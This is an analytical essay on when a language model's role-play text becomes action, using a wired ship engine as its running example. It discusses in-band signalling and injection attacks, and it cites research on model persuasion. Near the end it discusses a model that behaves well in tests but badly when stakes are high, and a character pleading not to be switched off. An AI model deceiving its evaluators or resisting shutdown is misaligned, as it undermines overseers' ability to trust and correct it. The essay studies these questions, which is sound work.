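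Davidson also wrote that "we never do more than move our bodies: the rest is up to nature", which sounds much like the claim that a model never does more than produce text. Yet he still held that people turn on lights. In one of his examples, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, which turns on the light and alerts a burglar. He counts these as three descriptions of one action. So other events between a sender and an effect aren't enough to show that the sender didn't produce it.

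The comparison has limits, though. A nerve and a muscle belong to the same body, but the harness's owner can change what a phrase does without changing the model. If the owner connects "Full ahead" to the ship's horn, the same words will sound the horn. The cadet also reads the director's line as part of the story, whereas a nerve signal has no audience.

The most serious difference is knowledge. On Davidson's view, someone who raises an arm intends to do whatever the body must do to raise it, and knows they are doing so, even if they've never heard of muscles. The ship's director has no comparable knowledge, because nothing in its input distinguishes a real engine from a fictional one. The nerve comparison still defeats the argument that the model did nothing because something else took the last step, but it doesn't make the model and harness a single agent the way a person is. A director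 whose prompt described the real engine would be more like the person raising an arm.

The dispute also matters less under a weaker sense of "agent". Alvarez and Hyman (1998), in *Agents and their Actions*, describe an agent as anything that makes things happen, and observe that people ordinarily extend the idea to lifeless things, as when oxygen rusts iron. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Agency*, the word's earliest known use in English, in a 1471 treatise on alchemy, was for a force that can act on matter. In this sense, the model, the harness and the throttle valve all act on the engine.

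### Causing a movement and intending it

Acting intentionally takes more than having an effect. On the causal theory of action, pioneered by Davidson and probably the most widely accepted account, a person acts intentionally when a desire and a belief explain and cause the act. In the encyclopedia's example, Larry goes to Gus the barber because he wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. To start the ship's engine intentionally, the director would need something like a desire for the engine to speed up and a belief that its line would make this happen.

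Whether language models have beliefs and desires at all is disputed, but either way the four cases support the conclusion that the effect on the engine can't be evidence of what the model intended. The model's computation is identical in all four up to the line, so if its intentions depend only on what happens inside it, they must be identical too, even when its words only reach a screen. The effect on the engine, however, differs from case to case.

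People can also do things they don't intend. For Davidson, a person is the agent of an event if they did it intentionally under at least one description. If someone empties a cup on purpose, thinking it holds tea when it holds coffee, spilling the coffee is their action, though not an intentional one. If the coffee spills because somebody else jogs their hand, the spill isn't their action. Davidson also counts sinking the *Bismarck* as the action of an officer who torpedoes it thinking it is the *Tirpitz*.

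For the director, the relevant description would be something like "writing the next line of the chase". If the model does that intentionally, starting the engine is also its action, though an unintended one, as sinking the *Bismarck* was for the officer. If the model does nothing intentionally under any description, the engine's movement is only an effect of the model's output.

Even for people, having the right belief and desire isn't enough to make a movement intentional. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be free of the weight of another man on the rope and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This belief and desire unnerve him so much that his hands loosen. They caused the movement, but he didn't let go intentionally.

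Some philosophers respond by requiring an intentional movement to adjust to circumstances as it goes on. The climber fails this condition because his hands wouldn't have moved differently if the rope had been stickier. A director that sends one order without checking its effect also fails, but one that reads the shaft speed and corrects its orders could pass. However, the engine controller also passes, and few people would say it wants anything.

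## What separates a script from a command?

When an actor in a play about a ship calls "Full ahead", a stagehand plays a recording of an engine. When a captain calls it on a real bridge, an engineer opens a throttle. The words and tone of voice may be the same, but the responses differ, probably because the stagehand and the engineer follow different conventions about what to do when they hear those words. If so, whether a piece of text is a script or a command depends on who or what receives it, whatever the director intends.

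### Orders on a stage

In *How To Do Things with Words*, the philosopher J. L. Austin studied utterances that do something, such as make a promise, place a bet or name a ship, instead of reporting something. They work only if there is an accepted procedure and the right people carry it out correctly and completely in the right circumstances. If the purser conducts a wedding that only the captain may conduct, nobody gets married, and Austin calls this kind of failure a misfire.

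An order can also misfire if the speaker lacks authority. If one castaway on a desert island tells another to pick up wood, the other can reply that he doesn't take orders from him. A ship's captain does have the authority to give orders. Such requirements determine whether an order is valid, not whether the engine moves, which depends on the five conditions.

Austin says that words of this kind are "hollow or void" in a peculiar way when an actor speaks them on stage. An actor who promises to marry the heroine hasn't promised anything. Austin calls this use of language parasitic on its normal use, but sets it aside without explaining how the words lose their force on stage.

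Austin points out, though, that a void act can still have consequences. In one of his examples, a man walks up to a new ship before its launch, smashes the bottle, names the ship the *Mr. Stalin* and kicks away the chocks. Nobody had chosen him to name the ship, so it doesn't have that name, but with the chocks gone it may well slide into the water. In the same way, the director's line could be void as an order and still open the throttle.

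In *The Logical Status of Fictional Discourse*, Searle (1975) tried to explain what Austin had set aside. He compared a newspaper report with the opening of a novel by Iris Murdoch, in which a lieutenant potters in a Dublin garden in 1916. The reporter commits herself to the truth of what she writes, and must believe it and be able to give evidence for it. None of these rules bind Murdoch. She hasn't made a mistake if the lieutenant never existed, even though her words have their ordinary meanings.

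Searle argues that Murdoch pretends to make assertions, without intending to deceive. Ordinary rules connect what people say to the world, and the conventions of fiction suspend those connections without changing what the words mean. "Full ahead" in a story still means full power forwards, but it doesn't oblige anyone to supply it.

He adds that people pretend to do one thing by really doing something simpler. Children pretend to drive a parked car by really turning the wheel and moving the gear lever. A novelist really writes sentences and only pretends to assert them. The children's game is safe because the engine is off. If it were running, their movements might move the car, even if everyone understood it was a game. The director's sentences are as real as those movements, and the ship's parser receives only the sentences.

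Plays complicate the distinction because their scripts can also contain real instructions. Searle compares the text of a play to a recipe for a cake. When John Galsworthy writes in *The Silver Box* that an electric light is burning, someone has to switch on a lamp. But the theatre company knows which directions to carry out and which to pretend to carry out, so if the script calls for full ahead, the company plays engine noise and perhaps shakes the floor.

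The audience shares this understanding. Searle describes a contract between author and reader about how far the conventions of fiction apply. That contract doesn't cover the ship's parser. The parser has its own conventions, such as putting each order on a separate line, but these connect the words to the engine, and nothing in its code breaks that connection when somebody starts telling a story. A programmer could add a "game" switch that sends every order to a virtual engine. This would work like a convention of fiction, but only when somebody remembered to turn it on.

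### Is fiction only pretence?

Novelists may be performing a real act of their own, perhaps inviting readers to imagine something. Searle rejects this idea because he thinks the meaning of a sentence determines what act it performs. He argues that a special act, such as telling a story, would need special meanings, so readers of novels would have to learn the language again. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* gives the example "You'll be more punctual in the future", which can be a prediction, a command or a threat with the same meaning each time.

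Searle could concede this without changing the conclusion about the ship. If "Full ahead" is part of an invitation to imagine a chase, it still isn't an order to the engine room. The invitation also requires someone who can accept it, as the cadet can and the parser can't.

According to Halion (1989), Jacques Derrida argued that no use of language is exclusively normal or exclusively parasitic, so we can't separate fictional promises from real ones. Halion replies that we can draw the distinction, though not within Austin's own work. The wired ship gives Derrida some support, since it shows how easily a line from a story can take effect outside it. But that doesn't make the two settings the same, because theatre audiences don't expect an actor to keep a promise of marriage made on stage.

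### One order in four places

Philosophers also distinguish between using words and mentioning them. A captain who tells the engine room "Stop engines" uses the phrase, while a teacher who says that "stop engines" has two words only mentions it. In written English, quotation marks often show the difference.

The use of "full ahead" depends on where it appears. In a stage direction, such as "The captain signals full ahead", the playwright uses the words to tell an actor what to pretend to do. In a quotation, such as "The mate swore he had heard 'full ahead'", the writer mentions words that someone else may have used. In a log entry, such as "03:10 Full ahead", an officer uses the words to record an order. The entry is false if nobody gave that order, though an order can be foolish but not false. In a tool call, the words are an instruction to the dispatcher to set the engine to full power.

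A person can usually tell a script from a command at a glance, but the cues don't carry over to software. In the request that the ship's dispatcher receives, the word "ahead" is in quotation marks. In English, these could suggest that the word is being mentioned rather than used, but in this format they only mark where a value begins and ends, and the dispatcher then uses that value.

A whole tool call can also be a mention. If the cadet asks what an engine order looks like, the director might print a valid example, and a parser that doesn't distinguish examples from orders would run it. Adding "for illustration only" would help only if the programmers had written the parser to look for that label.

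### The engine order telegraph

Ship controls went from sending messages to operating engines long before language models existed. On early steamships, captains gave orders by shouting or by using a bell or speaking tube. From the later nineteenth century, many ships had an engine order telegraph, a stand on the bridge with a lever and a round dial marked "full", "half" and "slow" for each direction, along with "stop", "stand by" and "finished with engines".

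When an officer moved the lever, a bell rang in the engine room and a pointer moved on a matching dial. An engineer answered by moving a handle to the same position, which moved a second pointer on the bridge, so the officer knew the order had arrived. The engine itself didn't respond until the engineer worked its controls by hand.

In about the 1960s, shipbuilders began to fit direct bridge control, in which a similar lever sets the engine's speed through pneumatic or electrical equipment. The dial kept its old wording. On many of these ships, the crew can also transfer control back to the engine room, so that the bridge lever only sends a message again. An officer can therefore push the same lever to "full ahead" on two days, with the same intention, and move the engine directly on only one of them, depending on how a switch at the receiving end is set.

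Direct control let the bridge lever run the engine without an engineer judging the order first. Before that, an engineer below deck might have had no view of the quay, but he would have known that the bridge had signalled "finished with engines" an hour earlier. If the pointer then swung to full ahead, he could phone the bridge and ask whether someone had moved the lever by accident, perhaps while polishing it.

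It's easy to exaggerate this loss. A captain about to hit something needs an engineer who obeys at once, and most of the time engineers did. They also made mistakes, such as running the engine astern when the dial read ahead. Direct control removed that source of error and some of the delay, and its designers added automatic protections, such as preventing an engine from starting when the oil pressure was too low. But these protections cover only problems that somebody foresaw, while an engineer could also question an order for a reason nobody had foreseen.

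### Story and orders on one line

Machines that receive content and control signals through the same channel are prone to confuse them. Engineers call this arrangement in-band signalling.

Exchanges in the American long-distance telephone network once sent each other control tones on the same lines that carried callers' voices. A tone of 2,600 hertz marked a line as free. Hobbyists discovered that if they played this tone during a call, the equipment would treat the line as free while they were still connected to it. They could then play further tones to set up a new call without charge. The equipment responded the same way whether a tone came from an exchange or a toy whistle.

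Databases can have a similar weakness. A carelessly written website may build a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a name to search for. If that text includes punctuation that marks the end of a name in the database's language, the database may treat whatever follows as part of the command. Programmers call this an injection attack.

The ship's director also produces story and orders in a single stream. The model has to mark the start of each order, with a fixed phrase or a special marker, so that the parser can find it. Many current products reserve special tokens for tool calls, which prevents users from forging a call by typing one. But a user's messages can still make the model more likely to write a call itself, because the prompt also mixes the owner's rules, the cadet's messages and the readings from the engine.

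Telephone companies eventually moved their control signals to separate circuits. This worked because callers produced the voices and exchanges produced the signals. On the ship, the director produces both the story and the orders, so even with a separate channel for orders, it could still send one because the plot required speed.

### Two drills on live channels

A drill is a fiction that organisations make as realistic as they can. It's safe only as long as every person and system that receives it treats it as a drill.

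On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, falsely showed a mass attack. According to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, data from a test scenario had entered the computers that handled real warnings. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that ten fighters took off, as did the plane from which the president would command forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

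Newspapers reported that someone had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive calls this a distortion, because the simulated attack came from software that was testing NORAD's computers and somehow reached the regular warning display. NORAD's commander, Hartinger (1980), wrote that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. The official records establish that live displays showed a simulation, but they don't establish how it got there.

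The people who wrote the scenario meant it as a test, but their intent had no effect on the displays. The content wouldn't have shown that it was a test either, because a good test looks as much like a real attack as possible. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate site, which GAO says cost $16 million.

People still had to judge what the displays showed. The alert led to a threat assessment conference among senior officers, the second of three possible stages. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) note in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that the third stage, which would involve the president, had never taken place.

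The senators were mainly investigating two later false alerts, in June 1980, which began with an even more ordinary message. NORAD constantly sent filler messages to other command posts to test the lines. These had the same format as a real attack warning, but with zeros where the number of missiles would go. On 3 June, a faulty chip changed some of the zeros to twos, and bomber crews started their engines.

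The command posts' staff soon concluded that the data was wrong. Satellites and radar showed no missiles, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and different posts were receiving different figures. NORAD then gave its filler messages a format of their own. (In a well-known story from this period, the president's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive dates this to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.)

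At 8:05 a.m. on 13 January 2018, a supervisor at Hawaii's emergency management agency telephoned the staff of the next shift to run a drill. According to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates broadcasting and telephone networks, the supervisor pretended to be US Pacific Command and played a recording. It began with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but then used the wording of a real alert, including the sentence "This is not a drill." Yoshioka (2018), in *False Missile Alert Investigation Released Miyagi Resigns*, quotes the state's investigator, who said that the message also ended with "exercise" three times and that staff had practised the protocol 26 times before.

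One employee thought the threat was real and sent an alert to the public: "BALLISTIC MISSILE THREAT INBOUND TO HAWAII. SEEK IMMEDIATE SHELTER. THIS IS NOT A DRILL." In *Hawaii False Missile Alert*, FCC official McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee that nobody else involved had made this mistake, so a rule requiring a second officer's approval, which the agency did not have, would have prevented the alert.

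The four national mobile carriers transmitted the alert within seconds. McGinnis explained that the alert systems don't let carriers question whether an alert is a mistake. According to the FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency*, the Hawaii agency took 13 minutes to announce on social media that the alarm was false, and 38 minutes to send a correction through the alert systems.

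The message passed first through the employee, who knew how drills worked and had heard the drill's wording many times, but still missed or misunderstood it. It then passed through the carriers' equipment, which had no way to treat an alert as part of a drill.

Several remedies followed. Fowlkes (2018) reported in *Ensuring Effective and Reliable Alerts and Warnings* that Hawaii now required two people to approve tests and live alerts. McGinnis said the FCC would recommend software that separated tests from live alerts more clearly. WLRN (2018), a public radio station, reported that the FCC had also advised emergency workers to stop saying "This is not a drill" in drills.

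That last piece of advice is sensible, but no phrase can guarantee that a speaker is serious. Davidson imagined an actor whose part is to warn people of a fire, shout that he means it, and tell them to look at the smoke. If a real fire breaks out in the theatre, he has no better way to warn the audience, because anything he shouts could be in the script. Emergency agencies can agree to keep "This is not a drill" for real alerts, but a role-play director has made no such agreement, and a character in a story about a missile attack might say it.

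### Does the author's intention decide?

The main rival to the receiver view is that the author's intention separates a script from a command. On this view, "Full ahead" is a script if its author meant it as fiction and a command if its author meant someone to obey it. Searle argues that nothing in a text's wording or grammar can identify it as fiction, so the author's intention must determine whether it is. Supporters of the receiver view can accept his point about wording but reject his conclusion about intention.

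Intention doesn't explain which words move a machine or set off an alarm. NORAD's scenario writers and Hawaii's supervisor all meant to run tests. An officer may push the bridge lever with the same intention on both days, whether or not the lever controls the engine directly. If the director's intentions depend only on its computation, they are the same in all four cases.

It is also unclear whether the director has any intentions. Searle points out that nobody can pretend without intending to. So if the director intends nothing, it isn't pretending, and someone else, perhaps the cadet or the ship's owner, must make its story fiction.

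But the receiver view can't be the whole answer either. A captain who shouts into a dead intercom has still given an order. And if a parrot squawks "Full ahead" near a voice-controlled engine and the engine speeds up, nobody would say the parrot had given an order.

These examples use "command" in two ways. Between people, a command is an order, and it requires somebody with authority who means to give one. In engineering, a command is an input that a receiver carries out, so a parrot can provide one without meaning to give an order.

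Intention also helps to explain what went wrong. We could tell that NORAD's displays were false by checking the sky, but to know that the data belonged in a test, we need to know what people meant it for. Someone reading the ship's logs might likewise find a valid order, a working dispatcher and an engine that responded correctly. They would recognize the mistake only if they knew that the owner had meant the story to stay on the screen.

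The receiver's conventions also come from people's intentions. The ship's parser treats "Full ahead" on a separate line as an order because a programmer decided it should. If anyone's intention made those words a command, it was the programmer's, and the programmer may have been thinking only of a simulator.

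## Can text act on the world when no machine is wired to it?

In the screen case, the director's line reaches the cadet but no parser. If the cadet runs down to the engine room and opens the throttle, the propeller turns just as it would in the live case. Text can therefore affect the world without a wire, in at least three ways. It may persuade a reader, a rule may give it legal force, or people may react to a prediction in a way that makes it come true.

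### Persuading a reader

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much text conversations change what people think and do, using four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants, not counting the human persuaders. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a language model or a human persuader, and then rated it again. A typical conversation took 14 minutes. Software assigned the partners at random, and nobody told participants whether theirs was a model or a human. A control group chatted with a model about something non-political.

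The table shows how many points each group of human persuaders moved people's ratings, compared with the control group, and how much further the models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Effect of the humans | Models' lead |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
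| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

The debaters included four world champions. They helped choose the topics, and the researchers paid them to prepare and offered prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of the debaters practised against the model that had beaten them and studied what it would have written at each point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance, and the models were still 4.1 points ahead.

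The models' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held a model to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were very bad at noticing when a partner's claims were false.

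In the fourth experiment, each participant received a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised over £800,000 for that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the model, Claude Opus 4.6, raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to text controlling a real engine, because it changed how much real money people gave away.

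The effects had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, typically ten months later. The models' effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The researchers also detected no effect on a new donation. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than changing one's vote.

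Another difference is that the researchers had instructed these models to persuade, whereas the ship's director is only telling a story. The results show that a model's text can change what people do, but they don't measure how often a chase scene would send a cadet running to the engine room.

### A chatbot companion and a real crossbow

Averages from volunteers are also a poor guide to how an unusual reader will respond. On 25 December 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told an officer that he was there to kill the Queen. Earlier that month he had created a companion called Sarai on Replika, an app for talking to artificial characters. He later pleaded guilty to three offences, including one under the Treason Act. In *R v Chail*, the judge, Hilliard (2023), sentenced him to nine years' custody, with treatment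 in a secure hospital first.

The chatbot's messages were inconsistent. Chail told it that he was an assassin, and later that his purpose was to kill the Queen. When he asked whether he was mad, it said it didn't think so, and when he asked whether he could go after his target earlier than planned, it reassured him. But it also wrote that it wanted to prevent his death and that his purpose was to live. It had suggested a romantic role-play, and he sometimes tested how real the romance was. It answered one day that it was "a robot through and through" and the next day that its love was real.

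The chatbot can't have given Chail the idea. Hilliard found that Chail had conceived of the killing earlier in 2021, before he was psychotic, and Chail bought the crossbow more than three weeks before he joined Replika. Hilliard accepted that Chail had lost touch with reality by Christmas Day, and that his belief that he was communicating with an angel through the chatbot was a delusion. Hilliard also gave weight to Chail's belief that he and Sarai would be together after death.

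The claim that the chatbot encouraged Chail comes mainly from the psychiatrists. One thought his loneliness and depression would have made him particularly vulnerable to the encouragement it appeared to give. Another, instructed by the prosecution, thought its supportive replies may have strengthened his intentions. The judge recorded both opinions but didn't find that the chatbot had caused the offences. His clearest finding about the effect of its words is that they helped stop Chail, who remembered being told that his purpose was to live and gave up his plan.

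That finding rests largely on what Chail told the police, and we can't tell from a single case whether he would still have gone to Windsor without the app, or whether he would have fired once he was there. But the case does show how much depends on the reader, because the same chatbot gave Chail both reassurance and a reason to stop, and he acted on each at a different time.

### When a rule makes words binding

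A marriage vow changes two people's legal position even if none of the guests finds it convincing. Like the other acts that Austin studied, it depends on an accepted procedure, which works much like the ship's parser. Such acts first change what people owe one another, and money or goods may move later.

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that a customer could travel first and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of when the ticket was issued. A linked page on the website ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, and the airline refused a partial refund, though one of its staff admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

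In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers (2024) took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website" and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, the difference between the fares Moffatt had paid and the reduced fares.

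Rivers based the decision on negligent misrepresentation rather than a contract, so it doesn't show that the chatbot created a discount. Negligent misrepresentation requires a duty of care, a misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. If Moffatt had ignored the chatbot, there would have been no loss to compensate, so its words had this effect only because Moffatt believed them. The case has limited authority because, as Business Law Today notes, it is not a court decision. Still, the tribunal's order to pay is an example of text with institutional force, since a validated copy would have the same effect as a judge's order once Moffatt filed it with the provincial court.

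A contract can be formed without anyone reading it. Under the Massachusetts General Court's *Section 14*, part of a state law on electronic transactions, two "electronic agents" (programs that deal on someone's behalf) can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did or reviewed the terms. The usual legal explanation is that any intention the contract needs comes from the people who programmed the machines and put them to use.

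UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations commission on international trade law, has published a model law that makes this explicit. The model law is a template that binds nobody until a country enacts it. Under its rules, a contract isn't invalid merely because no human reviewed it. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, an automated action is attributed to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. The accompanying guide describes automated systems as tools with no will of their own.

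Suppose the captain in the ship's story writes a letter ordering 40 tonnes of fuel, and the owner has carelessly let the story's letters go out by email to a real dealer. If the dealer accepts the order, the owner may have to pay for the fuel, even though no engine has turned. Under the model law, the owner couldn't avoid this just by saying that no human had read the letter.

Unlike the ship's parser, though, the law can take into account that a message is part of a story. Under an optional article in UNCITRAL's text, the other party can't rely on an automated action if the system's user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user didn't expect it. If the letter asks for the fuel before the smuggler reaches the headland, the dealer should probably have telephoned to check the order first.

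### Forecasts that make themselves true

A prediction can also change what it predicts. Suppose a harbour has enough fuel for 60 boats, and 40 fill up on a normal day. Each morning a notice board forecasts whether the fuel will run out. If the forecast is "no", the usual 40 boats come and fuel is left over. If it is "yes", the crews of 100 boats hurry to the dock, and the last 40 get nothing. Either forecast comes true, so the board could have a perfect record for years without anyone realising that it was causing the shortages.

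With probabilities, the effect can be less obvious. Let p be the published chance of a shortage and f(p) the actual chance once the crews have read it. The forecast is accurate when f(p) = p. Suppose that

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.8p

If the board shows a 0% chance of a shortage, the real chance is 10%. If the forecaster corrects the notice to 10%, more crews worry and the chance rises to 18%. Correcting it to 18% raises the chance to 24.4%. The corrections settle at 50%, because 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.5. The only accurate forecast is therefore 50%, five times the real chance when the board shows 0%. Other forecasts make themselves less likely to come true. For example, a crew that reads that their ship's ropes will snap may add more ropes.

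In the crew case, this could happen with a single line. Suppose the director is only predicting the next entry in the fictional ship's log and writes "21:40 Full ahead". The engineer sees it on his screen at 21:39, takes it for an instruction and opens the throttle a minute later. His reading turns a description, like the detective's list in Anscombe's example, into an instruction, like the shopper's list.

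In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) consider how people could safely use a model that only predicts. They compare a language model's training data to pictures from a set of cameras. Given the text so far, the model infers what state of the world probably produced it and predicts what the cameras would record next. They think this may be a good description of language models, though they are less sure about models further trained on human feedback.

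Their purely predictive model is "myopic", meaning each output is the best prediction it can make at that point, even if a worse one would make later predictions easier. They therefore imagine that it would never do something like turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its forecasts, unless it was predicting an agent that would do that.

Myopia doesn't solve the problem at the harbour. Both "yes" and "no" are perfect forecasts once they are on the board, so a myopic forecaster loses no accuracy by choosing either. Ordinary training on existing documents doesn't teach a model which to prefer either, because the next word is already written when the model predicts it, and the prediction can't change it. The problem arises only when people start to read and act on the predictions.

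The exception for predicted agents matters even more in a role-play, because the director mostly predicts what characters would do. Even a perfectly myopic model will write "Full ahead" when it is predicting what a reckless captain would say.

A model that only makes predictions can also affect the world when people use it to make plans. Hubinger and colleagues discuss a user who always picks the action that a model predicts will lead to the largest number of happy people. Since the model predicts only what cameras will show, the user could end up with people who merely look happy on camera.

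### How does this compare with the wired engine?

The live case differs from all of these in who can refuse, how quickly the effect follows and how predictable it is.

| Route | Who can refuse? | How fast is it? | How predictable is it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wired engine | Nobody on the path, though an interlock may block the order | Seconds | Nearly the same shaft speed each time |
| Persuasion | The reader | Minutes, though the effect may fade within months | Fairly steady on average, but uncertain for any one reader |
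| Legal rule | The other party, before agreeing or relying on the words | An obligation can arise at once, but payment may take years | High where the law is settled |
| Self-fulfilling forecast | Each reader, but only for themselves | As fast as people react | Low if several forecasts could come true |

The drop in a director's empowerment understates how much protection a human who can refuse provides. An engineer who obeys at random half the time halves the director's empowerment, but real engineers refuse selectively. An engineer who has looked out at the quay will probably obey "Stop engines" and question "Full ahead", so he mostly refuses the orders that would do damage.

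Refusal is less useful at the harbour. A crew may realise that the forecast of a shortage is baseless, but if everyone else believes it, the fuel will still run out. That crew may then have to join the queue too, which makes the shortage worse.

The legal route can be slow. In Moffatt's case, the chatbot gave its answer in November 2022, and the tribunal ordered payment in February 2024. Both sides had time to argue about what the words meant, which nobody can do in the few seconds before a propeller turns.

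Unwired text can reach many people at once, which is its one advantage over wired text. If a million people read a message and one in 10,000 acts on it, a hundred people act, even though nobody could have predicted which ones.

### Does a free choice break the chain?

One objection is that in most of these cases the text did nothing, because a person made a free choice between the text and the outcome. The donors could have kept their pound, Chail could have stayed at home, and the engineer could have left the throttle alone. We say that an arsonist burned down a barn, not that the shopkeeper who sold him the matches did. Under a similar idea in law, the new intervening act, one person's free and informed decision can end another's responsibility for what follows.

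The donation experiment is a good test of this objection. Every participant was free to keep the money, but the researchers randomly assigned whom they talked to, which is the kind of intervention on the text that the earlier causal test requires. People who talked to the model gave 14.7 pence more on average than people who talked to a canvasser. If a free choice cut the link between text and effect, the two groups should have given about the same. We can't tell which donors would have given anyway, but the conversations must have changed how much some people gave.

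The objection works much better as a point about responsibility, since the shopkeeper isn't to blame for the fire if he had no reason to suspect anything. Hilliard likewise held that Chail's responsibility was "still significant", without deciding that the chatbot had no influence. He reduced the sentences because of Chail's mental disorder and made no separate reduction for the chatbot's encouragement. The American lawsuit *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, brought after a teenager's death, raised the further question of whether a chatbot's maker should be held responsible for such influence.

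Even as a point about responsibility, the objection holds only if the person understood what they were choosing. An engineer who mistakes the director's line for a real order does choose to open the throttle, but he thinks he is obeying his captain and doesn't know that the captain is a character in a cadet's game. The less he knows about where the words came from, the more his part resembles the dispatcher's.

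When two programs form a contract, there may be no human choice between the words and the obligation. In that case, the last human choice was to switch the system on, before either program had produced any text. Likewise, when a role-play's text is wired to a real engine, somebody chose to connect the engine before the story began.

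## Does it matter that the model is only playing a role?

The propeller turns at the same speed whether an order comes from a story or from an officer on watch, so the ship hits the quay even if the director was only playing a part. But the role does affect how likely a model is to write the order, so it matters to anyone estimating how often the engine will start.

### From played characters to real money

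Shanahan and colleagues begin their argument with a base model, which has been trained only to predict text. It continues in whatever character its prompt introduces. Later messages add to the description or override it, and a user can lead the model, sometimes by accident, into a role its makers never intended. The training data contains many stock characters, such as the rejected lover and the rogue AI that attacks people to protect itself.

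The model also needn't settle on one character. Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with twenty questions. A human player picks an object and sticks to it, while a model in the same role only produces answers that fit its earlier ones. If the guesser gives up, asks what the object was and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. Shanahan and colleagues think the same is true of characters, so they compare a model to an improviser rather than to an actor who has studied a part.

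It follows, they argue, that we shouldn't take a character's desires for the model's. A character may beg not to be switched off, but the model has no agenda of its own behind the plea. In their phrase, it is "role-play all the way down". (By Searle's test, it isn't even pretending.)

But so far the agent has only sent messages. Once it can use email, social media or a bank account, they write, "its role-played actions can have real consequences". A user it has tricked into sending real money to a real account will find it "little consolation" that the agent was only playing a role. They suggest that the difference between acting for oneself and playing at it then "starts to look a little moot".

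People who reject this account of what a model is can still accept the warning about money, because the payment goes through whether or not the model has desires. Shanahan and colleagues acknowledge that the account describes base models, and they are unsure how well it fits models with further training, which would include almost any commercial model the ship's owner might use.

### A simulator and its characters

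The role-play account borrows from *Simulators* (2022), an essay by a writer called janus, which compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen during an exam, but if the student fails, we attribute the failure to the student, not to the laws. In the same way, janus distinguishes the simulator, the rule that continues a text, from the simulacra, the characters and things that appear in the text.

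One simulator can produce characters with opposite aims. The ship's director writes for both the crew trying to catch the smuggler and the smuggler trying to escape, and it may spoil either side's plan to improve the plot. If we tried to infer the model's goal from its characters' goals, we wouldn't know which character to choose. On this view, even the helpful assistant in an ordinary chat is a character. When it answers "Paris" to a question about the capital of France, Shanahan and colleagues would say that the model is playing someone helpful and well informed.

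janus also rejects the idea that the model is an agent that loves playing roles. Such an agent should want its text to become easier to predict and should resist anyone who tried to stop it predicting. Ordinary training on existing text gives a model no reason to develop these preferences, because a prediction can't change what comes next. On this view, no agent is playing the roles. The argument is good for pure predictors but weaker for models that have also had reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and, in some forms, their effects.

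janus doesn't claim that a simulator is harmless. The essay asks whether actions aren't "what ultimately matter", and it adds that a model needn't care about the consequences of its actions for them to be as deadly as an agent's.

### The alien actress

The opposing view is that whatever plays the characters may have goals of its own. *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* is a play in which two invented speakers, the pessimist Doomimir and the optimist Simplicia, debate this view. A shoggoth is a shapeless monster from horror fiction and a popular image for a language model. Doomimir compares a model to an alien actress who can play a drunk convincingly while sober, and whose lines don't reveal what she plans to do after the show.

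Simplicia answers that safety depends only on behaviour, so it doesn't matter whether the actress is "really drunk" as long as she stays in character. If her own goals differ from the character's, her behaviour must differ too under some conditions, and people can look for those conditions and train the fault away. Simplicia's example is a program that learned to run to the right-hand edge of a video game's levels because the coin was always there in training. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training levels was enough to correct it.

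In his best reply, Doomimir compares a system with goals to a con man who borrows $5 and pays it back. The repayment is weak evidence that he would repay a larger loan, because he may have repaid the $5 to get one. The system could likewise behave well in every test and badly when the stakes are high. Doomimir also asks whether Simplicia could have predicted the coin mistake, since with a powerful enough system there may be no chance to correct a mistake afterwards.

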